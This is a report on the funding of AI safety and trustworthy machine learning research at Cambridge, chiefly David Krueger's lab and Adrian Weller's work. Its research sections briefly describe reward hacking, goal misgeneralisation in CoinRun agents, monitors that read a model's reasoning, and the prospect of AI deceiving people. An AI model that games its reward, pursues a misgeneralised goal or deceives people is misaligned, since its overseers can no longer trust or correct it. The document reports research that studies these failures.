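# Funding of machine learning safety and trustworthy AI research at Cambridge

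## The Cambridge group and the kinds of money behind it

The Machine Learning Group at the University of Cambridge is part of the Computational and Biological Learning Lab in the Department of Engineering. Machine learning systems learn a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The group specialises in probabilistic machine learning, where a system assigns probabilities to a range of possible answers and revises them as data come in. Some of its members also study how to make AI systems safe, or at least dependable. Philanthropists, a charitable trust, British public funders and technology companies have all paid for this kind of work, on very different terms. Those terms determine how much a funder can direct the research, rather than just support work the researchers had already chosen.

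### The people and their subjects

Safety is a small part of the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's work. In *About Us*, the group calls its research very broad and names Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising probabilities, as a particular strength. Its applications range from neuroscience to finance. Only two of its 22 research topics, fairness and interpretability, are safety subjects by name.

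David Krueger works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In the spring of 2021 he was new to the faculty of the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, as Adam Gleave noted in *May 2021* (2021), a report from the Long-Term Future Fund, which uses donations to make mostly small grants aimed at reducing catastrophic risks. Krueger's former staff page at the lab listed reward modelling and reward gaming first among his interests. In reward modelling, researchers train one model to predict which outputs people prefer and use its scores to train another. Reward gaming happens when the model being trained earns high scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure.

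Krueger has since moved to the University of Montreal, where he is an assistant professor, according to *David Krueger*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that appointed him to an AI chair in 2025. The profile describes his Cambridge job as a former one, and the Cambridge Machine Learning Group now lists him among its past members. Some older pages are out of date, including the Computational and Biological Learning Lab's *Contact us*, which still lists him in room 437. Some alignment work has continued at Cambridge. *Usman Anwar*, a personal page with papers from 2026, says Anwar is in the final year of a doctorate at the Cambridge lab under Krueger's supervision. Anwar's recent work examines whether a monitor can detect signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning.

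Adrian Weller works on trustworthy machine learning, which aims to make learned systems fair, interpretable and robust enough to rely on. A former trader, he has held a machine learning post at Cambridge since 2015, according to DeepAI's *Adrian Weller*. The University of Cambridge listed him as Director of Research in Machine Learning in mid-2026. He also heads work on safe and ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and directs a programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge-led centre on the effects of AI.

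In an early 2018 interview with the University of Cambridge, Weller said that "transparency" covers several needs. Someone contesting a decision needs a different kind of explanation from a developer debugging the system. An accident involving a driverless car might require yet another kind, so that somebody can be held to account. He was also working on ways to detect and remove some forms of bias automatically, and on getting systems to perform well outside the laboratory.

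The wider group contributes work on uncertainty and robustness. A system with good estimates of its own uncertainty can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong. Its estimates should be calibrated, meaning that about ninety of every hundred predictions made with 90 per cent confidence turn out right. In the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Computer says YES (but is it right?)* (2017), Zoubin Ghahramani, then Professor of Information Engineering, said of machines that make decisions that "when they are unsure, we want them to tell us". A robust system keeps working when conditions differ from those in its training data.

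Richard Turner and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato are two of the professors who continue this work. Turner is the Cambridge lead for the Probabilistic AI Hub of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the UK's public funder of engineering and computing research. Hernández-Lobato became a lecturer at Cambridge in September 2016 and a full professor in October 2025. He also holds posts at two AI companies.

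How much of their research counts as safety research is a matter of judgement. Turner's main applications are weather and climate, and Hernández-Lobato's include the design of molecules. *Rich Turner*, the group's website, lists 19 doctoral theses by former students, two of which have fairness or robustness in the title. Better uncertainty estimates may well make AI safer, but they are also useful for forecasting rainfall, and grants for that work are not safety grants.

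### What each kind of money lets the funder decide

An unrestricted gift does not tie the recipient to a fixed list of projects. When the Long-Term Future Fund backed Krueger's new lab, Gleave, one of the fund's managers, weighed the risks and benefits of giving money this way. The main risk was that Krueger might spend it on something the fund would not have chosen, such as a particular doctoral student. But unrestricted money would let Krueger make a quick offer to a student facing a deadline from a rival university. Krueger also had every reason to recruit well, and Gleave doubted that the fund was any better at judging the candidates. Gleave firmly supported leaving the gift unrestricted. The fund still knew roughly what the money would pay for, since Krueger had applied for funding for students and computers.

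A personal fellowship pays for one named researcher. Weller holds a Turing AI Fellowship, a UK government award that runs for about five years and supports a stated research plan. The applicant writes the plan, and the funder approves it and chooses whom to fund. Other personal awards focus more on the researcher. The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs exist to bring leading researchers to Canada and to support those already there, according to *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair*, published by Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Krueger now works.

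Students can hold fellowships too. Anwar has one from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and one named after Vitalik Buterin. Such fellowships can support a lab's research without appearing among the grants to its head.

A centre grant founds or sustains an institution. The funder chooses the centre's theme, host and total funding, and the centre's directors divide the money among projects. The Leverhulme centre, which studies the future of intelligence, began with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. The University of Cambridge Department of Engineering described trust and transparency, the part closest to the Machine Learning Group, as just one of the centre's projects. The Trust therefore decided very little about any one paper on interpretability.

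In a partnership, a company helps plan the research before it starts. The group has a Prosperity Partnership with Microsoft, under an EPSRC scheme in which a university and a company support a joint programme. Of the four kinds of money, partnership funding gives the funder the most say over topics.

Company money also takes other forms. Headlines on the Cambridge Machine Learning Group news pages record $750,000 from Google for the Automatic Statistician, a tool that analyses data and reports how certain its findings are, and $200,000 from Facebook for a doctoral programme that Cambridge runs with Tübingen. Unlike Google's award, Facebook's donation was for training rather than a named project, so it looks much more like a gift than a partnership.

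### Selection, steering and capacity

A funder can affect research through selection, by choosing someone who already works on the subject; through steering, by writing topics or applications into the terms of the funding; or through capacity, by paying for students, staff or computers that the work needs to happen. One grant can do all three, and each leaves different evidence.

Work that a researcher published before an award is evidence of selection, and Krueger is a clear case. When the Long-Term Future Fund considered the application, Gleave could already point to three safety research agendas that Krueger had co-written and three technical papers. In *David Krueger*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, Krueger says that worry about the effects of advanced AI was the reason for entering the field, so later grants cannot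 have caused that interest.

If a funder steers research, this should show in the topics named in the funding terms, but the wording can be misleading. UKRI's *Machine Learning for Tomorrow*, the public record of the Microsoft partnership, justifies the research as a foundation for deploying AI "ethically, safely, and at scale in products and services". This may have been what Microsoft wanted, but it may equally have been the Cambridge applicants' own aim, or their guess at what a public funder hoped to read. A named topic is good evidence of steering only if the researchers were not already working on it, or if the funder's call for proposals asked for it.

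Some computer purchases added research capacity by making new experiments possible. Gleave reported that the Cambridge lab had about two GPUs, the processors used to train neural networks, per student. The GPUs were spread across many small machines, and a student there confirmed that the shortage wasted time and limited which experiments people could run.

It is harder to tell whether a grant adds students, because a good applicant often has another way to pay. Gleave suspected that most of the fund's grants for doctoral study had only let students start their degrees earlier than they otherwise would have. Krueger's first applicants had fewer alternatives than most because his job offer came after many funding deadlines had passed, and UK scholarships for students from abroad are scarce.

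To illustrate the tests, suppose a donor gives £300,000, with no conditions, to a lab of four doctoral students. Two of them have scholarships. The gift pays for the other two, at £100,000 each for the whole degree, and the remaining £100,000 buys 20 GPUs at £5,000 each. This takes the lab from eight GPUs to 28, or from two per student to seven. Each student writes two papers a year, and three-quarters of the lab's papers are about safety, the same share as in the five years before the gift.

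On these numbers, the donor did not steer the lab's research, since the gift's terms name no topic and the share of safety papers did not change. Selection played a large part, because the donor chose a lab that already spent three quarters of its effort on safety. The gift's effect on capacity depends on what the two new students would have done without it. With two students the lab would have written three safety papers a year, and with four it writes six, so the gift added three a year if neither student could have come otherwise. If one would have won a scholarship anyway, the lab would have had three students and written 4.5 safety papers a year, so the gift added 1.5. If both would have won scholarships, the gift added only computers, and the evidence that they mattered would be an experiment too big for eight GPUs.

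Suppose instead that the donor had insisted on spending the last £100,000 on interpretability, a subject on which nobody in the lab had published. Two interpretability papers the next year would be good evidence that the donor had steered the lab's research, unless the head of the lab had advertised for an interpretability student before the donor called.

### Reading the records

The sum listed in a funding record is often not what the lab received. For Krueger's research at Cambridge, Open Philanthropy "recommended" giving Cambridge in America $250,000, spread over four years. That would be $62,500 a year if paid in equal parts, but a recommendation does not show that the money was paid. The same caution applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises recommendations for donors, chiefly the investor Jaan Tallinn.

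Adding up listings can also count the same money twice. The Long-Term Future Fund listed a $200,000 grant to Krueger, but arranged to receive the first $120,000 of any award he won from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund had then awarded exactly $120,000, the two listings would have totaled $320,000, but the lab would have had $200,000 to spend. ARM Fund's *David Krueger* also lists $200,000, dated 15 February 2021 and for much the same purpose, which is almost certainly the same grant.

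Public grants raise a different difficulty, because a consortium's total is shared among several universities and researchers. Turner reports over £30 million of funding "as a Principal or Co-Investigator", which means as leader or as one of several named applicants. A figure compiled that way can include a grant's full value even if other people spent most of the money. Turner and Hernández-Lobato lead the Microsoft partnership together, so each could fairly list the full amount, and adding their two lists would count it twice.

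Acknowledgements in papers are weaker evidence still. Authors thank whoever paid them during the work, whether or not the money influenced their choice of subject. David Burt, a former doctoral student in the group, had fellowships from Williams College and the chipmaker Qualcomm, according to the Computational and Biological Learning Lab's *David R. Burt*. If he thanked both funders in a paper on Bayesian inference, that would not show that either was the reason for the research. Showing that requires the terms of the award, or a purchase the experiment depended on.

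Cambridge has other groups that study AI and its risks, but the total excludes their funding unless it paid for the Machine Learning Group. The group most likely to be confused with it is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which works on threats to humanity as a whole. CSER lists Krueger on its team pages, and Weller is one of its advisers. The report that announced the grant to Krueger's lab also lists a $6,917 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, made outside the regular application round, for a research assistant to two CSER researchers, Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin. The total excludes that grant, as well as the EPSRC fellowship of Jat Singh, who studies trust in technology in the Department of Computer Science and Technology. It includes only the part of the Leverhulme centre's £10 million that paid for members of the Machine Learning Group.

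## Philanthropic gifts to David Krueger's lab

David Krueger's Cambridge lab started with philanthropic funding, and most of the amounts disclosed by funders are from its first few months. Three funders announced awards in the first half of 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists the largest, $1,000,000 from Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy later made several more awards, some to Krueger's students instead of the lab.

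| Date | Funder | Sum | Route or recipient | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | Up to $200,000 | Krueger | Computers and researchers' salaries |
| April 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $250,000 over four years | Cambridge in America | Krueger's machine learning research |
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,000,000 | Cambridge in America | General support of the research group |
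| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Unstated share of $16,604,737 | Krueger | Alignment projects on deep learning |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $140,050 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Its collaboration with Krueger |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Share of about $1,840,000 | Lauro Langosco | Doctoral fellowship |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute | Unstated | Usman Anwar | Doctoral fellowship |
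| After April 2021 | Open Philanthropy | £5,000 | Usman Anwar | Machine learning research with Krueger |

In 2021, David Krueger's lab received two awards through Cambridge in America, a charity that collects American donations for the university. Neither was for a named project. Open Philanthropy filed its grant under risks from advanced AI, but described the purpose only as Krueger's machine learning research.

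The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that supports university researchers working on catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — David Krueger Collaboration* lists the grant to BERI as $40,000. Good Ventures funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Open Philanthropy updated its own figure in August 2023, so the $40,000 is almost certainly an early figure for the same grant.

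### What the money comes to

The three awards of 2021 total $1.45 million, but the lab may have had less to spend because the Long-Term Future Fund was due a $120,000 refund from any Survival and Flourishing Fund award. If Tallinn gave $1.12 million and the listing shows only the lab's part, the lab could have had the full $1.45 million. If the listed $1,000,000 was his whole gift, $120,000 of it went back to the Long-Term Future Fund and the lab could have had $1.33 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also listed $675,000 from Tallinn for the Long-Term Future Fund's general support in the same round, which might include the refund but might equally be a separate gift.

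Open Philanthropy supplied 17 per cent of the 2021 money if the higher total is correct, or 19 per cent if the lower one is. Tallinn's share was larger than it appears in the listings, because his money would also have repaid most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grant. That would have left the fund paying only $80,000 and Tallinn about three-quarters of the total.

Both totals are upper limits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some recommended grants might fall through if the donors found them too difficult or slow to complete, and the Long-Term Future Fund had promised "up to" $200,000. There is better evidence that the Long-Term Future Fund's grant arrived. The ARM Fund, which has the same grantmaking team, reports that Krueger's group used the grant for work that led to several safety papers.

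Krueger's share of the April 2022 money is harder to estimate. Open Philanthropy had invited applications for alignment projects on deep learning systems, the many-layered neural networks behind most modern AI. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* originally listed a total of $14,459,002 and did not name Krueger. A later version from Good Ventures, with an amount updated in May 2025, lists $16,604,737 and includes Krueger under "truthful and honest AI". The difference of $2,145,735 is not a reliable estimate of what Krueger received, because the later version also adds three other academics and removes four people.

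Each version names 24 recipients. If they had split the later total equally, Krueger would have received about $692,000, and Open Philanthropy's share of the lab's funding over the two years would rise to more than two-fifths. An equal split is unlikely, but the 2021 figures alone are not enough to call Open Philanthropy a minor funder.

The amounts of the students' fellowships are also hard to determine. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* describes about $1,840,000 over five years for eleven doctoral students, an average of roughly $167,000 each. But Open Philanthropy split the cost of five of the fellowships, including Anwar's, equally with the Future of Life Institute, so the individual amounts probably differed.

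### How Tallinn's million was calculated

The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates money through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". In the first half of 2021, six recommenders assessed applications on behalf of two donors, Tallinn and Jed McCaleb. For each applicant, a recommender entered a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The recommenders revised their curves as they discussed the applications. The donors drew similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much they valued letting each one allocate another dollar. The participants could then simulate many ways of delegating the money, and the donors could adjust the results before settling on final amounts.

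A simplified example shows how the curves determine dollar amounts. Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar to lab A is worth 10 points, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $1 million. Lab B starts at 5 points and also falls to zero at $1 million. With $500,000 to allocate, the recommender gives it all to A, because A's next dollar is worth more than 5 points until A has received the full $500,000. With $800,000, A gets $600,000 and B gets $200,000, and another dollar is worth 4 points at either lab. A second recommender who sees no value in A gives it nothing, but this does not reduce the first recommender's allocation to A.

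The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its process generally favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund, rather than looking for those that excite every recommender. Krueger's award was the fourth largest of the round, but the six recommenders may not all have rated his lab highly. None of them vetoed the award, though any one of them could have done so to keep it off the published list.

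One of the recommenders, Oliver Habryka, was also a regular manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had just decided to support Krueger, so the two awards were not fully independent endorsements.

### Adam Gleave's case for the lab

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement gives no reasons for individual awards, but Adam Gleave explained the Long-Term Future Fund's grant in a report. He thought there were too few places to study technical safety, because only the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, had a critical mass of academics working on it, and a handful of other labs were just starting. Many doctoral students who cared about safety therefore ended up in labs that worked on something else. Gleave had advised applicants to put the quality of a programme ahead of working on the topics they thought important.

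A lab at a strong university would spare some students that choice. Gleave also expected its graduates to save six months to a year of reading the safety literature and working out what they thought of it.

Gleave saw a larger but less certain benefit in reaching other academics. Many people in AI safety had come to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thought this suggested that the field was missing most of the available talent. A Cambridge lab could recruit students who were interested in safety but knew little about it, and could influence senior researchers nearby.

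Gleave did not think this argument would justify funding a lab at just any university, because in his view most of the best academic AI research came from the top 20 or so. Cambridge qualified, although he would have been more excited by a lab at Stanford or MIT.

Gleave also thought the money would make a difference, pointing to the shortages of scholarships and GPUs. He had looked through a list of Krueger's prospective students and found several who seemed strong. The ARM Fund later said that Krueger's group had fewer than two GPUs per member, none of them state of the art.

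Gleave admitted that leaving the money unrestricted made the results harder to predict, but still thought it the better choice. He also worried that one more lab would matter much less if supervisors became plentiful. More senior safety researchers were graduating and looking for faculty jobs, while growth in the number of doctoral applicants seemed to be slowing. Even so, he thought the grant "(barely)" met the bar for funding on its short-term benefits alone.

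The shortages of scholarships and GPUs are the best-supported parts of this case because Gleave could check them at the time. The effect on other academics was a forecast. It would be hard to test even now, since a senior researcher at Cambridge who took up safety after 2021 might have done so because of Krueger or because language models had become much more capable.

Krueger took the job for similar reasons. In *AI x-risk reduction*, a blog post from early 2021, he estimated that an academic could produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. He expected to do more good by influencing other people than through his own technical research, whose likely impact he called "fairly marginal".

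In the post, Krueger also doubted that technology companies would tolerate much outspoken advocacy or support regulation that threatened their core business. When a reader asked how academics could keep up in subjects that need a lot of computing power, he nonetheless suggested partnering with industry or lobbying for "big government $$$". He also wrote that he was more optimistic than most people about what researchers could learn from toy problems.

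### What the lab went on to study

The donors appear to have been backing interests Krueger already had. Before 2021 he had worked on out-of-distribution generalisation (performing well on data unlike the training data) and co-written a research agenda on reward modelling. The lab's early papers on goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking continued both lines of work.

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent must avoid obstacles and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training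 levels greatly reduced the problem.

The researchers also made the end wall passable to check whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. It went straight through all 114 times. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward had put the highest value just before the wall, so it had learned a different wrong goal from the part that chooses actions.

Most of this research began independently of the gifts to Krueger. Langosco and Jack Koch each had the idea of demonstrating the problem, and AI Safety Camp, a programme for people trying out safety research, brought the authors together. Krueger joined after they posted the first version in May 2021.

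Krueger then suggested a formal definition. It compares two explanations of a path τ that the system takes: that an agent is pursuing some goal, or that a device is following a fixed policy without one. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),

where R is a possible goal, η(R) is how likely that goal seemed beforehand, and the sum runs over all the goals considered. A system shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward but its paths are, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues used this method to tell the two kinds of failure apart. A system that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99 per cent probability of being an agent. For one that moved at random once its starting position changed, the figure was about 7 per cent.

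The paper's funding statement names AI Safety Camp and Open Philanthropy, and lists the Long-Term Future Fund and the German Research Foundation as supporters of one author, Lee Sharkey. It does not mention Tallinn or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Open Philanthropy money could be Krueger's grant, Langosco's fellowship or something else. The Long-Term Future Fund also gave AI Safety Camp $85,000 in the same round as Krueger's grant, but it paid the money in April 2021, too late to have brought the co-authors together, since the paper came out in May.

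Reward hacking, or reward gaming, was even closer to Krueger's existing interests. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Designers often train a system on a proxy for what they want. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true reward.

For example, suppose a robot should earn two points for each hour of sorting parcels and one for each hour of cleaning, but the proxy counts only sorting. A robot that cleans for ten hours earns ten true points and no proxy points. One that sorts for three hours and then stands idle earns six true points and six proxy points. Training on the proxy favours the second robot, although the first does more useful work.

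Skalse and colleagues proved that leaving something out of a reward is usually not harmless, even if what remains is correct. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a system takes each action in each situation. When two rewards have different weights, some change in behavior nearly always raises one sum and lowers the other. If the system can follow any policy, including one that acts partly at random, a proxy reward is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same whatever the system does.

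This was mathematical work by two authors at Cambridge, one at Oxford and one in Montreal. The main result did not depend on new GPUs, so if the gifts helped, they did so by paying for people's time.

Research on both reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation has continued. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites Skalse and colleagues when it defines reward hacking. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a remedy for goal misgeneralisation, the problem seen in CoinRun. Standard training maximises average reward, so a system can do nearly as well as possible while neglecting situations that are rare in training. Minimax regret training minimises the largest gap between the reward a system gets and the best it could have got, so failures in rare situations matter too. In theory this rules out goal misgeneralisation. In grid-world tests, existing methods based on the idea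 were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

The lab also did research outside alignment. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists papers on predicting how neural networks improve with scale and on finding unusual groups of examples in training data. None of the 2021 awards excluded such work, though donors who wanted only safety research might have done so. In 2024 Anwar and Krueger helped write a long survey of the foundational challenges in aligning language models. Much of the field had turned to language models by then, so the lab's shift to them is weak evidence of a funder's influence.

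The heading "truthful and honest AI" in the 2022 awards is the only sign in any gift's terms that a donor steered the research. Truthfulness was not among the subjects Gleave had picked out in Krueger's earlier work, but the heading may only show where Open Philanthropy thought the proposal fitted best. The student fellowships gave fellows "a broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable.

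People close to the funders did influence the research through advice. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund when it backed Krueger, advised on the goal misgeneralisation paper, and one of its maze experiments came from an idea he had published in 2020. Gleave commented on a draft and later won an Open Philanthropy fellowship in the same year as Langosco and Anwar. The field was so small that researchers could generally tell what interested a funder even if its grants didn't specify a topic.

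The gifts' effect on the lab's capacity is clearest in its first year. By April 2022 Langosco and Anwar had won their own fellowships, which fits Gleave's view that strong students can usually find other money, though these fellowships were also philanthropic. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant probably mattered most for its timing, since Tallinn's much larger award was still on its way and the first students could not wait long for an offer. The lab later had money for more than doctoral students. In January 2024 the Krueger AI Safety Lab's *Krueger Lab AI Safety Internship 2024* advertised paid internships in technical research and governance, open to people working remotely.

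### After Krueger left Cambridge

Krueger moved to Montreal in 2024, before Open Philanthropy's four-year grant was due to end in spring 2025. If the grant was paid in equal yearly instalments, up to about $62,500 could have been left after the move. The grant was for the University of Cambridge, so any remainder would not have transferred with Krueger automatically, though it could have continued to support students such as Anwar who stayed.

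The Survival and Flourishing Fund has listed no further award to Krueger's group as of its 2026 round. Tallinn gave $4,000,000 in 2024 to Mila, Krueger's new institute, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity, but Krueger's name does not appear in the listing.

Unlike Tallinn's grant, at least one of Krueger's newer awards is for a specific project, though Krueger may well have proposed the topic himself. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences is supporting his work on "semantic test set contamination" in language models. Ordinary contamination happens when a model has seen the test questions during training, so a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Krueger's project studies a less obvious form of the problem, which could also make safety tests misleading.

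In 2025 Krueger founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns to stop the race to build superintelligent AI, and he took leave from his faculty job for 2026. Manifund's *Evitable*, a fundraising page, argues that most current safety work is unlikely to be enough if alignment proves hard. Evitable had been self-funded until then, and private donors had tentatively promised $40,000. It hoped for money from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had both helped start the Cambridge lab, but Evitable is not on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list. One donor, Josh Thorsteinson, said he preferred many small gifts because large funders would then be unable to constrain what Evitable said.

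## Public and charitable funding of Adrian Weller's work

Adrian Weller has had long-running support from a charitable trust, a national institute and the British government. Krueger's donors let him choose his projects, whereas Weller's funding came through institutions with their own purposes and, from 2020, came with a research plan.

### The Leverhulme Trust's ten-year grant

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, awarded Cambridge £10 million to set up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, expected the grant to last ten years and create about ten postdoctoral posts at Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London, Berkeley and elsewhere. That is £1 million a year, or £100,000 a year for each post if the centre spent nothing on a director or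 events. On those figures, employing one researcher on Weller's project for the whole decade would have cost at most £1 million.

The Trust probably did not choose AI as the topic. It had called for "bold, disruptive thinking", according to the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, and Cambridge responded with a proposal developed at CSER, which Ó hÉigeartaigh ran. Zoubin Ghahramani of the Machine Learning Group became the new centre's deputy director.

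Weller led the centre's project on trust and transparency. The University of Cambridge's *AI trust & transparency* divides the project into three strands. In the "transparency" strand, researchers would look for ways to show why an AI system made a particular prediction or decision. This is hard with neural networks, which learn tasks without producing a chain of reasoning that a person can follow.

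The "reliability" strand was about robustness. Engineers use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and the researchers hoped to find similar proofs that a system's probabilistic reasoning would be accurate. They also considered having a system monitor its surroundings for changes and switch to a fallback when those changes made it unreliable. For example, a driverless car trained only in dry weather might detect snow and hand control to the driver.

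Under "trustworthiness", the researchers would study whether machines need a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. A machine with that ability might work better with people, but it might also be better at deceiving them. The researchers planned to explore both possibilities with psychologists.

Ten years had passed since the award by December 2025. The money may have lasted longer, because Ó hÉigeartaigh did not expect research posts to begin until April 2017, and ten years from then would end in spring 2027. He also said the centre would try to build longer-lasting funding on top of the grant. Weller still credited the Trust for support in August 2024.

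### The Alan Turing Institute

Besides heading safe and ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, Weller has been its Programme Director for AI, according to the University of Cambridge. The institute has also supported Umang Bhatt, who took a doctorate in the Machine Learning Group with Weller as his adviser. As a doctoral student, Bhatt had a placement at the institute under its enrichment scheme. The University of Cambridge reported that he planned to work with the Safe and Ethical AI programme on fairness, transparency and robustness, and to use the institute's policy expertise to meet regulators. Those contacts may have helped him as much as the money, since an engineering department has fewer of them. He later worked at the institute as a senior research associate.

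In April 2024, EPSRC (2024) published a review whose panel recommended funding the institute for another five years. In July 2025, Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote to the institute that its "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented" to support defence, national security and Britain's own AI capabilities (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*).

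The institute was already cutting jobs and dropping projects, and staff were unhappy about it. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation on 4 September 2025. Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reports that at a staff meeting afterwards, the chair and senior managers allegedly said ministers had no interest in digital society and policy. They suggested that work on health and the environment might continue with money from outside government. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, objected that the country needed a body to give dispassionate advice on the ethical use of AI.

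By late October 2025, 78 of the institute's projects had closed, finished or moved elsewhere, according to Computer Weekly. Some civilian research continued after the change. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) reported plans to forecast weather, oceans and sea ice faster and to cut emissions from transport and manufacturing.

UKRI published the findings of its midterm review of the Alan Turing Institute in April 2026. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praised the institute's science but found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The headline of UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed 'unsatisfactory' in review* (2026) was harsher than the review. The panel wanted a single mission built around national resilience, security and defence. It also told the institute to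 bring back outside scientific advice and to agree with EPSRC on how to measure value for money. UKRI asked for a new plan by September 2026, which independent assessors would examine.

George Williamson, the institute's new head, has accepted the change of mission. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reported his view that national resilience would be the main focus. Williamson also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities that some people in the industry assign to AI wiping out humanity. On 30 November, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress". This may have been the follow-up assessment that UKRI promised in April.

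It is unclear how these changes affected safe and ethical AI. UKRI's summary of the April review does not mention it, and Computer Weekly did not name the 78 projects. The managers' alleged remark about digital society and policy suggests that some of it was at risk. But The Alan Turing Institute has continued to promote research on children's rights in AI development and governance alongside its newer mission to protect national infrastructure, so it has probably not dropped ethics altogether.

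The technical side of Weller's subject should be easier to defend under the new mission than fairness, which is harder to present as a matter of national security. Williamson told the Guardian that Britain should not depend solely on systems "we can't inspect or control". Interpretability research is partly about inspecting systems, and models used in power stations or by the military need to be reliable.

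### The Turing AI Fellowship

On 27 November 2020, UKRI announced fifteen Turing AI Acceleration Fellowships, backed by £20 million from the government. They were for mid-career researchers with the potential to become world leaders within the five years of the award. One went to Weller for trustworthy machine learning and another to his Cambridge colleague José Miguel Hernández-Lobato for molecular design.

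UKRI announced the total but not the individual awards. The average is about £1.3 million a fellow, or £1.5 million including the £2.3 million that UKRI added because some applications focused on fundamental mathematics. Companies and other partners had promised the fellows more than £10 million in total, an average of about £670,000 each. Some of that was in kind, which can mean staff time or data, so it can't all be counted as cash on top of the grant. If Weller's five-year fellowship began soon after the announcement, it ended around the start of 2026.

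Weller planned to develop theory and practical algorithms for fairness, interpretability and robustness, and to apply them in criminal justice and healthcare. Both fields involve high-stakes decisions and, according to UKRI's summary of the plan, have "clear outcome goals". In the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge machine learning experts announced as Turing AI Fellows*, Weller said that machine learning could make judicial decisions more consistent and improve patient outcomes. He said it also raised ethical concerns, which he would address with "expert partners".

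The plan was to deal with trade-offs in context, and an example from criminal justice shows why context matters. Suppose a court uses a tool to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In each of two groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those rated high-risk reoffend, as do 10 per cent of those rated low-risk, so in one sense the tool treats the groups alike. But 50 people in group A reoffend and only 20 in group B.

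For the numbers to add up, the tool must rate 80 people in group A high-risk, including 32 who do not reoffend, and 20 people in group B, including eight who do not reoffend. It therefore wrongly labels 32 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend (64 per cent), compared with eight of the 80 in group B (10 per cent). A court could reduce the gap by using a different cut-off for each group, but then a "high-risk" rating would mean something different for each group. Mathematics alone cannot determine which kind of fairness a court should want, so a researcher has reason to talk to judges and defendants as well as programmers.

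The scheme did not require anyone to study trustworthiness, and other fellows worked on brain-computer interfaces and on computing with light. But according to *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, the government expected every fellow to consider safe, ethical and responsible AI at all stages of research. UKRI's summaries of five of the fifteen plans mention trust in some form. Applicants may have been responding to the funder, or trust may have been a popular subject in 2020.

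The latest fellowships have a different purpose. In November 2026 UKRI announced 20 fellows, who will receive more than £39 million in total, an average of nearly £2 million each. Seventeen of the awards help experts in other disciplines to use AI, and three bring AI researchers to Britain. UKRI's rules require applicants for the second kind to have been based abroad for at least two years. A machine learning researcher already working at Cambridge, as Weller was in 2020, would not fit easily into either scheme. The awards still include work on trustworthiness by Jocelyn Monroe, a physicist at Oxford, who will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for spotting extremely rare events.

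### From the plan to the papers

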